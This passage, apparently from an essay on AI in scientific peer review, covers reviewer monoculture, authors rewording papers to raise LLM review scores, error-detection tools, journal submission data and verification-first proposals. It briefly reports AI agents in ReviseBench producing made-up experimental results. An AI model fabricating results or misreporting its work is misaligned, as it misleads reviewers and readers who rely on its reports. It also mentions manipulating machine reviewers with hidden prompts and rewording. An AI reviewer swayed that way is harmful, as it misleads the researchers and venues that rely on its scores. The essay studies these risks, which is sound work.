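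The evidence is thinnest on whether machine review leads researchers to use more similar methods. No published study appears to have measured this, but the criticisms that machines make give some idea of what researchers would be pushed to change. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three LLMs with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The LLMs more often complained about too few comparisons with baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), while the human reviewers more often raised computing costs.

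An author who expects a machine reviewer to flag missing comparisons will run more of the usual ones, and many papers would be better for it. But a paper on a new question may have no usual comparison to run, so its author would have to invent one or accept a lower score.

None of the evidence from published papers separates the effect of machine review from the effect of AI writing help. Excess vocabulary shows that an LLM was used on the text but not why, and Hao and colleagues measured AI use in research generally. The timing also makes it less likely that machine review has been a major cause so far. AAAI ran its pilot in autumn 2025, and most of these datasets end that year, so at most they could reflect authors who guessed that individual reviewers were using chatbots.

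### When reviewers share their mistakes

The stronger argument for worrying about sameness concerns how papers are selected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop across a region. The paper's main result is that decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgement.

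Suppose four human reviewers score a paper. Each score is typically off by 2 points, but the reviewers' errors are unrelated and partly cancel, so the average score is typically off by only 1 point. Now suppose four copies of a machine reviewer score the same paper. Each is typically off by 1.5 points, but they all make the same error, so their average is also typically off by 1.5 points. The machine panel is therefore less accurate than the human panel, even though each machine is more accurate than each human.

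Baumann and colleagues address the objection that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. They argue that human errors partly cancel out because they are spread across people with different expertise, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors.

Their data fit this argument but don't prove it. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers, but accurate reviewers would also agree with each other. Human reviewers' errors aren't fully independent either. If everyone in a field distrusts an approach, adding another reviewer from that field won't help the approach's supporters.

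Shared preferences among reviewers would hurt unusual papers most, because their authors depend on finding a sympathetic reader somewhere. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount that NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014, and again in 2021, and that one committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. This inconsistency is embarrassing, but it also means that a paper rejected at one venue may do well at another.

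Suppose an unusual but good paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of three venues. If the venues decide independently, its chance of getting into at least one is about 66%. If all three rely on the same machine reviewer and always reach the same verdict, the chance stays at 30% however often the author resubmits. Weak papers would also lose their extra chances, which is a benefit of consistency.

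Economic models don't all predict serious harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it analyzes. But overall welfare can be high even when the same people are rejected everywhere, and science may depend unusually heavily on a few odd papers.

Machine reviewers could suppress novel research, but this has not been shown. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which models put technical soundness ahead of novelty and may have penalized innovative work. In the comparison of 300 ICLR submissions, human ratings distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but none of the three LLMs' ratings did. Both results suggest that machines have trouble recognizing exceptional work, but they don't show that machines would keep it out of the literature. Showing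 that would require experts to identify original papers without seeing any reviews, and then a comparison of how often human and machine panels rejected those papers.

### What common forms are good for

Some sameness is useful. A doctor reading 50 trials of sleep apps benefits if every paper reports the number of participants in the same place, and nobody gains from an original way of describing a randomized trial. Standard sections also make omissions easier to spot.

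Papers can also become more alike because more people have learned the accepted style. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) describes LLMs as a possible "linguistic equalizer", because the growing complexity of abstracts comes mainly from authors who aren't native English speakers. It adds that LLM revisions bring writing closer to the norms that senior researchers favor, but somewhat reduce linguistic diversity. The benefit probably outweighs that loss for researchers whose papers used to be rated lower for awkward English.

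Human reviewers also enforce conventions. They ask for the expected baselines, complain about missing related-work sections and dislike unfamiliar framing. The common template for computer science papers spread under human review. A fair assessment of machine review would therefore compare it with the pressure to conform that authors already face.

Human reviewers expect different things in different fields, and even two reviewers of the same paper can differ. A historian and a computer scientist can each write the way their own colleagues expect. If venues in both fields adopted the same machine reviewer without adapting it, historians and computer scientists could have to meet the same expectations.

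## Over repeated rounds, would papers improve or only score better?

Suppose the researchers with the sleep-app trial ask a chatbot to review their draft before submitting it. The chatbot objects that data from one clinic can't support a claim about everyone with insomnia, that the paper omits the result for daytime tiredness, and that two percentages don't add up. The researchers narrow the claim, add the result and correct the percentages, which improves both the paper and its score.

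Other authors do the same, so scores rise across the field. A venue with limited places then raises its cutoff or switches to a stricter model, authors start consulting that model too, and a second round begins. The sleep researchers have already corrected their arithmetic, but the new model flags their four-week trial as too short. They can spend a year running a longer trial or a few minutes writing a paragraph explaining why four weeks is enough.

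If the paragraph raises the score as much as the longer trial, few authors will run the trial, and later rounds will mostly produce paragraphs. The contest is productive when the reviewer checks work that takes about as much effort to fake as to do, or that authors can't fake without a serious risk of exposure. Such checks often need more than the text of the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports a finding by Luo and colleagues (2025) that access to the code, logs and execution records behind a paper raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%.

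The first round of review is likely to improve a paper the most, because it catches mistakes that the authors would have fixed if they had noticed them. The effect of later rounds depends on the venue.

### Feedback before submission

The best evidence that machine feedback improves papers comes from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into parts, spends more computation on the difficult ones, checks proofs and experiments, and merges its findings into one report. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how authors used it before the 2026 deadlines of two conferences, ICML and STOC (a leading conference in theoretical computer science). The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions.

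Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 31% said they had run new experiments because of the tool's report. More than a third said the tool had found a significant problem in their theoretical results that took over an hour to fix. At STOC, where authors usually write more rigorous proofs, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported such a problem. One author described a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and forced the team to change or add seven or eight pages.

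These are real improvements, though the survey probably exaggerates how common they were. The researchers work for Google, the answers are self-reported, and the survey received fewer than one response for every five papers. The tool's design also helped, because each paper got one report with no score or ranking, so authors had nothing to maximize and no second attempt. Even so, Jayaram and colleagues warn that such tools may remove obvious flaws and make papers superficially stronger, so that reviewers have to work harder to find serious flaws.

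An earlier study, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), tested a tool that does give marks. NeurIPS authors must complete a 15-question checklist, which asks, for example, whether the paper discusses its limitations, and justify each answer. The tool, offered to volunteers, compared these answers with the paper and marked each as fine or in need of improvement. Authors submitted 184 different papers, some more than once.

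Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful, and about as many planned to make changes. But of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications on the checklist and only six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. When authors resubmitted a paper to the assistant, more than half of the justifications they had changed were at least twice as long as before.

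Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether the marks could rise without any change to the paper by having another LLM rewrite only the justifications. The average mark rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained invented details, yet the assistant gave them full marks. Authors had found the same assistant helpful, so a tool's usefulness to honest authors doesn't show that it can safely judge dishonest ones.

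Feedback also changes what authors do outside conferences. In a randomized experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, AI feedback raised the rate of revision within a month by 12.55%, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. Few authors revise a preprint that quickly, so the absolute increase was small, and a revision isn't always an improvement.

*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a working platform where AI reviewers returned reports in about 10 hours on average and authors could revise and resubmit. Resubmitted versions generally had higher median AI scores. The platform's developers take this as a sign that authors refined their work. The higher scores could equally mean that authors learned what the reviewers liked, or that authors whose first scores were low by chance were the most likely to resubmit.

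Some of the rewording authors do to score better with machine reviewers probably helps human readers too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes APRES, a system that revises a paper's presentation without changing its core scientific content. Experts often preferred the revised versions.

### Finding errors, and false alarms

Correcting an error improves a paper whatever the reviewer thinks of it, so optimizing for machine reviewers could produce better papers if those reviewers detected errors well. In 2025, models were tested on SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 confirmed errors. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems that any model reported matched a confirmed error, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

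Newer systems find far more errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested them on 26 of the mathematics and computer science papers, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 with a single request, and the Paper Assistant Tool, using the same model, found 26. Jayaram and colleagues graded the answers less strictly than the original study did, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and the model may have been trained on the published corrections. The test also didn't count false alarms, and authors in the two conference pilots often complained that the tool called a correct proof wrong.

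A false alarm does less harm before submission than after it. An author who knows the proof can usually see that the objection is mistaken, and loses only the time spent checking it. After submission, a hurried reviewer may copy the same objection into a review, and the author has to persuade several people that the proof is right.

A machine that can find errors doesn't necessarily lower its score because of them. In an experiment summarized in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) edited accepted papers, making 391 changes that broke the support for a scientific claim and 540 that left the reasoning intact. The automated reviewers they tested did not score the two groups significantly differently. An author who repaired such a flaw could therefore expect no higher score from these reviewers, while Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that rewording alone can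 raise a score by more than a point.

### Feedback for reviewers

Venues can also make the rounds more productive by improving the criticism authors receive. A request for a comparison with a named method encourages authors to run an experiment, rather than reword the introduction as they might after a complaint of "limited novelty".

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial of LLM feedback for reviewers, which ICLR ran in October and November 2024 during reviewing for its 2025 conference. After a reviewer submitted a review, an LLM suggested improvements, which the reviewer could ignore. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) explains that the tool looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional tone. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the suggestions, which were not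 used in decisions.

In the trial, an LLM gave feedback on 18,946 of 44,831 reviews. Reviewers revised 5,031 of these, or 27%, and adopted 12,222 suggestions. The revised reviews were clearer and more informative, and discussion during the rebuttal period increased. Some reviewers would have revised without prompting, so the tool didn't cause all of these revisions. Still, the LLM made human reviews more specific without giving authors a machine score to aim for. The trial doesn't show whether the papers improved.

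### What happened at one journal

Most evidence on real submissions comes from computer science conferences. One exception is *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by the AI task force of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. The task force analyzed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. It ran Pangram's AI-text detector on the abstracts and, using 230 full manuscripts, confirmed that abstracts were on average a fair guide to the full text.

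Submissions rose by 42% between two periods of almost two years, starting in January 2022 and January 2024. Gartenberg and colleagues call the first period "before ChatGPT", but about half of it came after the chatbot's release in November 2022, so the comparison may understate the change. Papers with signs of AI writing account for nearly all the growth, but some of these papers must come from authors who would have submitted anyway and began to use AI.

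The abstracts became much harder to read by a standard readability formula, with their average score falling 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. The formula is a crude measure of good writing because it penalizes long words and sentences. Abstracts with more AI text did better on some other measures, with fewer passive sentences and more specific detail.

Editors liked the heavily AI-written papers least.

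| AI score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

This doesn't prove that AI made any paper worse. Authors who write weaker papers may rely on AI more. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant. The journal has to process the papers either way. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60.

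Career incentives seem to have contributed. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools that began publishing more in a set of top journals after a ranking based on those journals appeared in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions per school rose by about one paper more at these schools than at matched schools, and the extra papers all showed some AI writing. The difference shrank when the team excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the measure of incentives is indirect.

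Reviews changed as well, and more than 30% now show some AI use. Reviews with more AI text discussed theory more and data less than other reviews of the same paper, after allowing for each reviewer's habits. An author can often answer a comment about theory by rewriting, whereas a comment about data may require new data, so this shift would push authors towards rewriting rather than collecting new data. So far the AI-assisted reviews have had no detectable effect on the journal's decisions, perhaps because editors discount them.

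*Organization Science* therefore shows what happens to a journal when AI makes papers easier to write but people still decide which ones to publish. Its authors had little reason to expect a machine to judge their work, and heavy use of AI didn't help their papers get accepted.

### Do AI reviews favor AI-written papers?

Authors might do better with AI-written papers if the reviewers used AI too. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tested this using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. The study classed a text as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that an LLM had produced more than 15% of it.

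In the ICLR data for 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviewers gave higher average scores than unassisted reviewers, and the difference was larger for LLM-assisted papers. Those papers averaged 4.15 out of 10 from unassisted reviewers and 4.78 from assisted ones, a difference of 0.63. Papers without detected assistance averaged 5.12 and 5.37, a difference of 0.25.

But the LLM-assisted papers tended to be weaker. Sharma and colleagues used one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. LLM-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, and scored the best papers about the same. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from leniency that any weak paper would have received. When the team looked only at papers that had both kinds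 of review, the extra gain for LLM-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, the extra gain was close to zero.

Favoritism could still exist on a smaller scale. In one analysis, papers of middling quality still showed an extra gain of about half a point. The study contains only a few hundred LLM-assisted papers with a quality rating, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Reviewers were not randomly assigned to use an LLM, and those who chose to may have done so for papers they found dull or hard to follow. The scores were also recorded after the discussion period, when reviewers had seen one another's opinions, and the detection method was based on the vocabulary of older OpenAI models.

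If the main result holds, authors gain little by writing like an LLM, but weak papers benefit from an LLM-assisted reviewer however they are written, so their authors have less reason to finish the work before submitting. For comparison, the team also generated reviews entirely with GPT-4o. Those would give authors even less reason, because nearly all the ratings were 6 or 7 regardless of the paper's quality. Guo found that newer models can be far harsher, but a reviewer that gives almost every paper a 2 gives authors no more reason to improve their work.

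### When a machine also writes the paper

An automated research system can go through many more rounds of review and revision than a person can. Some systems already have a reviewer built in. The AI Scientist (Lu et al., 2024) and its successor generate ideas, run experiments, write papers and evaluate them. CycleResearcher uses automated reviews to revise its papers. If the reviewer in such a system fails to check something, every paper the system produces can have the same weakness.

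The number of papers AI can produce is no longer the obstacle. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a public run in which one system, FARS, produced 166 complete papers on 67 AI topics. In 282 structured reviews of 140 of these papers, the average score was 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% of the papers averaged 6 or more. Too little experimental evidence was a major weakness. In economics, *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in the journal *Management Science*, reports that Project APE's public dashboard lists more than 400 AI-generated papers from two months.

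Newer systems will probably score higher, but unsound papers can pass machine reviewers, so higher scores can't establish that the research is better. ReviseBench, a test based on 12 ICLR papers, provides more direct evidence because AI agents must respond to reviews with new code and experiments as well as new text. The agents' revisions fell well short of the human authors' final versions, and some contained incomplete experiments or made-up results.

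AI systems may do more and more of this work properly. If so, the contest could become much more productive, because running an experiment a reviewer asks for would take little more effort than explaining why it wasn't run. Reviewers would then need an easy way to tell real experiments from invented ones. In a randomized study of 103 teams checking whether published research could be reproduced, human teams succeeded 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams about 37%. The last figure may already be out of date, and repeating the study with current models would show how much of this checking venues can automate.

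### More papers, or more authors?

Gartenberg and colleagues describe three possible futures for peer review. In the first, the surge of weak AI-written papers ends as journals learn to filter them out. In the second, the volume of submissions drives away the best reviewers and editors until AI agents review AI-generated papers. In the third, AI helps researchers ask better questions, but this requires journals and universities to change what they reward. They think the second may be the most likely if these institutions do nothing.

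Submissions will probably keep growing faster than the supply of reviewers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) counts 18,791 reviewed papers at ICLR 2026 and 40,458 at ICLR 2027. At the 2023 to 2025 growth rate, ICLR 2027 would have had about 26,400, so that rate doesn't explain some 14,000 of the papers.

AI is a likely cause of rising paper output, but its contribution is hard to measure. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) estimated that authors who adopted LLMs posted 36% more preprints on arXiv and 60% more on SSRN. Renault and colleagues (2026) objected that the estimate dates adoption from an author's first paper flagged as LLM-assisted, and authors whose output is already rising are more likely to have a paper flagged. In their simulations, the method found similar increases even when LLMs had no effect. LLMs may still affect output, but this method can't measure the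 effect.

Even moderate growth in submissions can cause long delays at a journal that is already busy. *Fighting Fire with Fire* models the expected response time as 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of papers a journal can process in a month and *λ* is the number that arrive. Suppose a journal can process 100 papers a month and receives 80. If submissions grow by 22%, as they did at *Management Science* between 2024 and 2025, it receives 97.6. The gap between capacity and arrivals shrinks from 20 papers to 2.4, and authors wait more than eight times as long. The journal can avoid this by recruiting reviewers, spending less time on each paper or handing some of the work to machines. The last two would give authors more reason to write for a machine.

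A conference could test whether AI is behind the growth by comparing its total number of authors with its number of papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors, about three authors for every paper. If AI lets each researcher write more, that ratio should fall over the next few years while teams stay the same size. If the number of authors grows as fast as the number of papers, the field is mainly attracting more people. A return to the old trend at ICLR 2028 would also count against the forecast.

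### Who gains from cheap feedback

Authors who lack experienced colleagues have the most to gain from a free review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports that feedback in the arXiv experiment raised revisions by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked in places where English isn't the dominant language, and that the overall effect came largely from authors without established advantages. Good review tools don't have to be expensive. Kim, Yoon and colleagues have released an open-source reviewer for authors, which beat two rival tools on the team's own benchmark.

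At *Organization Science*, however, teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the native language were rejected without review at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after allowing for readability and AI use. Using more AI didn't reduce the gap. Their papers may differ in topic, methods or theory, which better English wouldn't change.

Making the contest productive can also conflict with making it fair. Checks that are hard to fake may take substantial resources to pass. If a machine reviewer asks for five more experiments, a large laboratory can run them over a weekend, while a doctoral student with one graphics card may have to leave them out. Rewording takes few resources, so a contest of wording is wasteful but more equal. Checks that need no extra resources, such as whether the numbers in a paper agree with its data, avoid much of this conflict.

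Most likely, basic mistakes and awkward English will become less of a disadvantage, while access to data and computing will matter more. A conference could test this by offering a good feedback tool to a random half of its authors and comparing acceptance rates. If the gap between rich and poor institutions is smaller among authors with the tool than among those without it, the optimistic view is right about feedback. If the gap is the same or larger, and reviewers mainly ask the poorer authors for more experiments, resources are the obstacle.

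### What an acceptance would be worth

An acceptance is evidence to readers, employers and funders that competent people examined a paper and thought it better than most. That evidence is weaker if reviewers spend less time on each paper, or if authors can easily imitate what impresses reviewers.

Both seem to be happening at ICLR. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022 and that reviewers have become less confident in their judgements. ICLR 2027 had more papers and less reviewing per paper. According to Gusev, complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. Papers may have become clearer, or LLM-assisted reviewers may notice unclear writing less. If papers have become clearer, clear prose now does little to distinguish them.

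*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) estimates that, with a paper's other marks held equal, its presentation mark has about a third as much weight in ICLR's decisions as its contribution mark. The ratio fell from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.334 in 2025, as one would expect if chairs were learning to discount polish, but two years of data are too few to establish a trend.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an analysis of 18,787 ICLR submissions by Knight (2026), which estimates that the link between acceptance and later citations has weakened. Citations are an imperfect measure, because acceptance itself draws attention to a paper and recent papers have had little time to be cited. Still, the finding fits the other evidence, and acceptance will probably keep losing value at venues that grow quickly and check little beyond the text.

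A better test would be to try to reproduce the main results of a random sample of accepted and rejected papers each year. If accepted papers can be reproduced more often than rejected ones, and the difference stays stable as machine reviewing spreads, the forecast is wrong. If the difference shrinks while review scores rise, authors have learned to score better without doing better research. Repeating the NeurIPS experiment with two committees would be easier but could mislead, because committees that rely on the same model would agree more often even if both were wrong.

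## What can journals and conferences do?

An acceptance will keep its value only if authors can't earn it mainly by rewording their papers. Journals and conferences can give machine reviews less weight, test machine reviewers before using them, check things that rewording can't change, or change what authors gain from each submission. Authors will still have some reason to write for machines under any of these policies, because they will suspect that some reviewers use chatbots on their own.

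### Giving machines less say

A venue can use machine-written reviews but leave scores and decisions to people, as AAAI does. Authors then have no official machine score to raise. They can still reword a paper to get a more favorable machine review, but that review affects the outcome only if a person reads it and acts on it. However, this policy saves little human work, so it doesn't help a venue that is short of reviewers.

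Venues can also limit LLM use to papers whose authors consent, as ICML did with its two policies. This respects authors who distrust LLMs, but the choice of policy seems to have had little effect on decisions. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a subset of ICML 2026 papers and reviewers to one policy or the other. The two groups had similar acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

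The experiment measured the effect of the rules, not of LLMs. Many reviewers broke the ban, and 36.5% of survey respondents under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use, often because of their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. An average could also hide a benefit to reworded papers if other papers in the same group did worse.

Opponents of these limits can cite evidence that machine reviews are now very good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under the experts' guidelines. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews without knowing which were which, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors preferred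 the AI reviews, which made incorrect claims about a third as often as the experts' reviews.

The comparison was demanding, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey had rated their human review as high or very high quality. But it better supports using machines to give feedback than using them to select papers. The service asked reviewers to help authors revise rather than judge whether a paper belonged in a journal, so authors who used it had little reason to write for a machine. King and Worthington also note that they didn't measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviews.

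*Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes a middle course for journals, using an LLM as a trained "frontline reviewer". In a plain-language summary, its authors add that submitting authors should have a right to respond, that human reviewers should remain responsible for final judgements, and that journals should run pilots first. Many reviewers would probably resist even this. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers didn't support official AI-generated reviews.

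### Testing a machine reviewer before using it

Baumann and colleagues set three requirements for venues that want to use AI in reviewing at scale. Organizers should first try to manipulate the system themselves, with rewritten papers as well as hidden prompts. They should know how often it raises false alarms. They should also publish its prompts, its model versions and how it fits into the review process.

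Baumann and colleagues consider current false-alarm rates of up to 35% too high for a tool that influences reviewers, though authors may still find it useful for checking their own drafts. The same rate can mean very different numbers of false alarms, depending on how the venue calculates it. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 papers, of which 100 have a serious error, and catches 80 of those errors. If it wrongly flags 35% of the 900 sound papers, reviewers get 315 false alarms. If 35% of its alarms are false, they get about 43. A venue should therefore publish the counts as well as the rate.

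Yang and colleagues propose a more specific condition, that revising only a paper's presentation should not raise its score. All three machine reviewers they tested failed to meet it. They have released their method for building test sets from recent preprints, so a journal or conference could repeat the test on papers that a new model is unlikely to have seen in training.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because a clearer paper may deserve a higher presentation mark. A fairer test would require only the soundness and contribution marks to stay the same. It would also rescore unedited papers to measure how much marks change by chance.

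A useless reviewer can also meet the condition easily. One that gave every paper a 2 would pass, and GPT-6 Astra came close to doing that in Guo's experiment. Yang and colleagues agree that passing alone wouldn't make a system safe to use. Venues should also test whether scores fall when the evidence gets worse, because authors have little reason to run experiments for a reviewer that doesn't penalize leaving them out. In *PaperAnchor*, removing a paper's experiments and all its tables lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100 with Claude Opus, about 2.5 with Claude Sonnet and not at all with Claude Haiku.

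Venues need to test machine reviewers for both error detection and vulnerability to manipulation, because a reviewer can be good at finding errors and still be easy to manipulate. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) tested review systems on conference papers with planted contradictions. Its own system detected errors well, but the study confirmed that such systems remain vulnerable to manipulation.

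These tests are affordable, since the rewriting experiments cost a few dollars a paper. Time is a bigger obstacle, because AI companies replace their models every few months and a pass for one version is weak evidence that the next would pass. Organizers would have to choose a model early, test it and keep it for the whole review period, even if a better one came out.

### Should authors see the prompt?

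The call to publish prompts conflicts with AAAI's decision to withhold them, which was partly meant to stop authors from tuning papers to its reviewer. Outsiders need the prompt to see which criteria the organizers set and whether they changed them partway through, but authors could use it to run a close copy of the venue's reviewer and test drafts against it.

Secrecy gives only partial protection. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, reworded papers kept more than half of their average gain even when a different model reviewed them. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy also favors insiders.

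Conferences could avoid much of the conflict by publishing the prompts after the submission deadline, when authors can no longer change their papers in response. At conferences like ICLR, where authors can revise during the discussion, the organizers would have to wait until the discussion ends. To prove that they hadn't altered a prompt, the organizers could post a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the submission deadline. This is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code.

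The next year's authors would still know a conference's old prompts, so the conference should test its system on the assumption that authors have read them. Rewriting the prompts each year would give some extra protection.

Journals take submissions all year, so they have no gap between review rounds when they could safely publish their prompts. They could instead show the current prompts to outside auditors in confidence, publish the audit, and release the prompts after replacing them. This is a weaker safeguard, because a few auditors will miss problems that thousands of authors might notice.

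### Checking claims instead of predicting scores

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* proposes that machines check claims and give people the evidence to weigh. Many developers instead try to make machine reviewers agree with human ones, which the paper argues is the wrong goal. Human scores come from a hurried process that relies on easy signals, so a machine that predicts them perfectly will miss what human reviewers miss.

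Its model starts from a paper's true value, *T*, and its score, *S*. Reviewers verify a share *q* of the work. For the rest they use proxies, such as a small gain on a benchmark or an impressive style, which add an error *Δ* unrelated to the true value. The score is

*S* = *T* + (1 − *q*)*Δ*.

If *r* is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true value, the correlation between score and true value is

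*ρ* = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*).

In the model, "verification pressure", *Λ*, is the number of claims that arrive, multiplied by the work needed to check one decisively and divided by the amount of checking the community can do. If *Λ* is 1 or less, reviewers can check every claim. If it is above 1, they can check only a share of 1/*Λ*.

Suppose proxy errors vary as much as true value (*r* = 1). If reviewers can verify half of the claims, the correlation is 0.89. If AI then doubles the number of claims and checking capacity stays the same, reviewers can verify only a quarter, and the correlation falls to 0.80.

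These figures are probably too optimistic. The formula fits a venue that checks part of every paper, but the paper assumes that reviewers verify each paper with probability *q* and otherwise rely on proxies. Under that assumption, (1 − *q*) should not be squared, and the two correlations are 0.82 and 0.76. More claims still make scores less accurate, but a venue that checks some papers thoroughly and others not at all does worse than the formula implies.

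The second part of the model concerns authors. An author spends a share *e* of their effort on finding the truth and the rest on proxies, and chooses *e* to maximize

*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)*γ*(1 − *e*).

Here *f*(*e*) is the reward for real work, which grows more slowly as the author does more of it, and *γ* measures how strongly reviewers reward proxy work when they rely on proxies. Authors do real work until a little more of it would add less reward than (1 − *q*)*γ*. If even the first bit would add no more than that, they do none.

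For example, suppose the marginal reward for real work falls steadily from 2 to 0 as authors devote more effort to it. If reviewers verify half the claims and *γ* is 2, authors spend half their effort on real work. If AI tools double *γ* to 4, they spend none. If reviewers then verify three quarters of the claims, authors go back to spending half.

The paper calls this collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while claims and the power of imitation keep growing. The model doesn't justify a claim that strong, because it assumes that proxy work never has diminishing returns, although experiments have found them for rewording, and it leaves out authors who care about being right. But the paper's central point is sound that more checking reduces the benefit of polishing, without the venue having to identify who has been polishing.

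The paper suggests that AI could link each main claim to its supporting evidence, run the authors' code, or look for conditions under which a result fails. For example, if a submission reports a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, an AI that verifies claims would retrain the system from several random starting points to see whether the gain survived. Rewording the introduction wouldn't affect the result of that test. An AI that imitates reviewers might instead praise the novelty and complain about missing citations.

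To limit the cost, venues could first check whether each paper's main claims point to code, data, proofs or other evidence, and fully review only the papers that pass. This would still be expensive in fields where one experiment takes weeks of computing. Authors with confidential data might not be able to comply, and small laboratories could struggle to prepare all their evidence for inspection. No conference appears to have tested the whole approach.

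### Results that a computer can check

In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a result in algebra whose original 1963 proof filled about 250 pages.

A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. It doesn't process the introduction, so a bold claim of novelty there can't affect the result. It also makes serious mistakes in a long argument much easier to find.

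However, the checker confirms only the formal statement. Someone still has to check that it matches the theorem described in the text and decide whether the theorem is interesting. An author could prove something trivial and present it as a breakthrough.

This kind of check works in mathematics, much of theoretical computer science, and work on software or cryptography whose claims researchers can state as theorems, but few other fields allow it. For the sleep-app trial, a computer could recompute the nine-minute difference from the data, but it couldn't prove that the researchers recorded the data honestly or that patients at one clinic resemble those elsewhere. In history or anthropology, there may be no calculation to repeat.

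### Good practice can become a target too

In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) warns that checks for good practice will also change what authors do. If venues reward visible signs of rigor, authors may neglect theory and exploratory work, which earn them no credit. They may also follow the expected methods without thinking more carefully.

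Hullman distinguishes basic integrity checks from "epistemic filters". Integrity checks look for problems like plagiarism, invented references or missing code. Epistemic filters treat features such as statistical significance, robustness or preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) as signs of good science. She finds integrity checks less controversial. She objects to the filters because years of debate over failed replications have produced no small, stable set of signals that separates good research from bad.

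Having a person make the final decision doesn't solve this problem. Once authors know that reviewers will see whether a paper passed a robustness check, they have a reason to do research that passes it. Hullman also disagrees with waiting to use AI in reviewing until someone builds a system that authors can't game, because she thinks any automated policy that directs reviewers' attention can be gamed. She wants developers to state what quality a signal is supposed to reveal, how reliably it does so, and which decision it should inform. People could then argue about the trade-offs.

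Hullman's objection is a good one against a universal checklist, but weaker against checking what a particular paper claims. A venue can test a result on another dataset if the authors say it holds across datasets, but it doesn't need to demand that test of a result presented as a first exploration. Authors could avoid some checks by claiming less, which would give them a reason to write cautiously. But Hullman's concern still partly applies, because authors could come to favor claims that are easy to test over important ones that aren't.

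### Separating criticism from scoring

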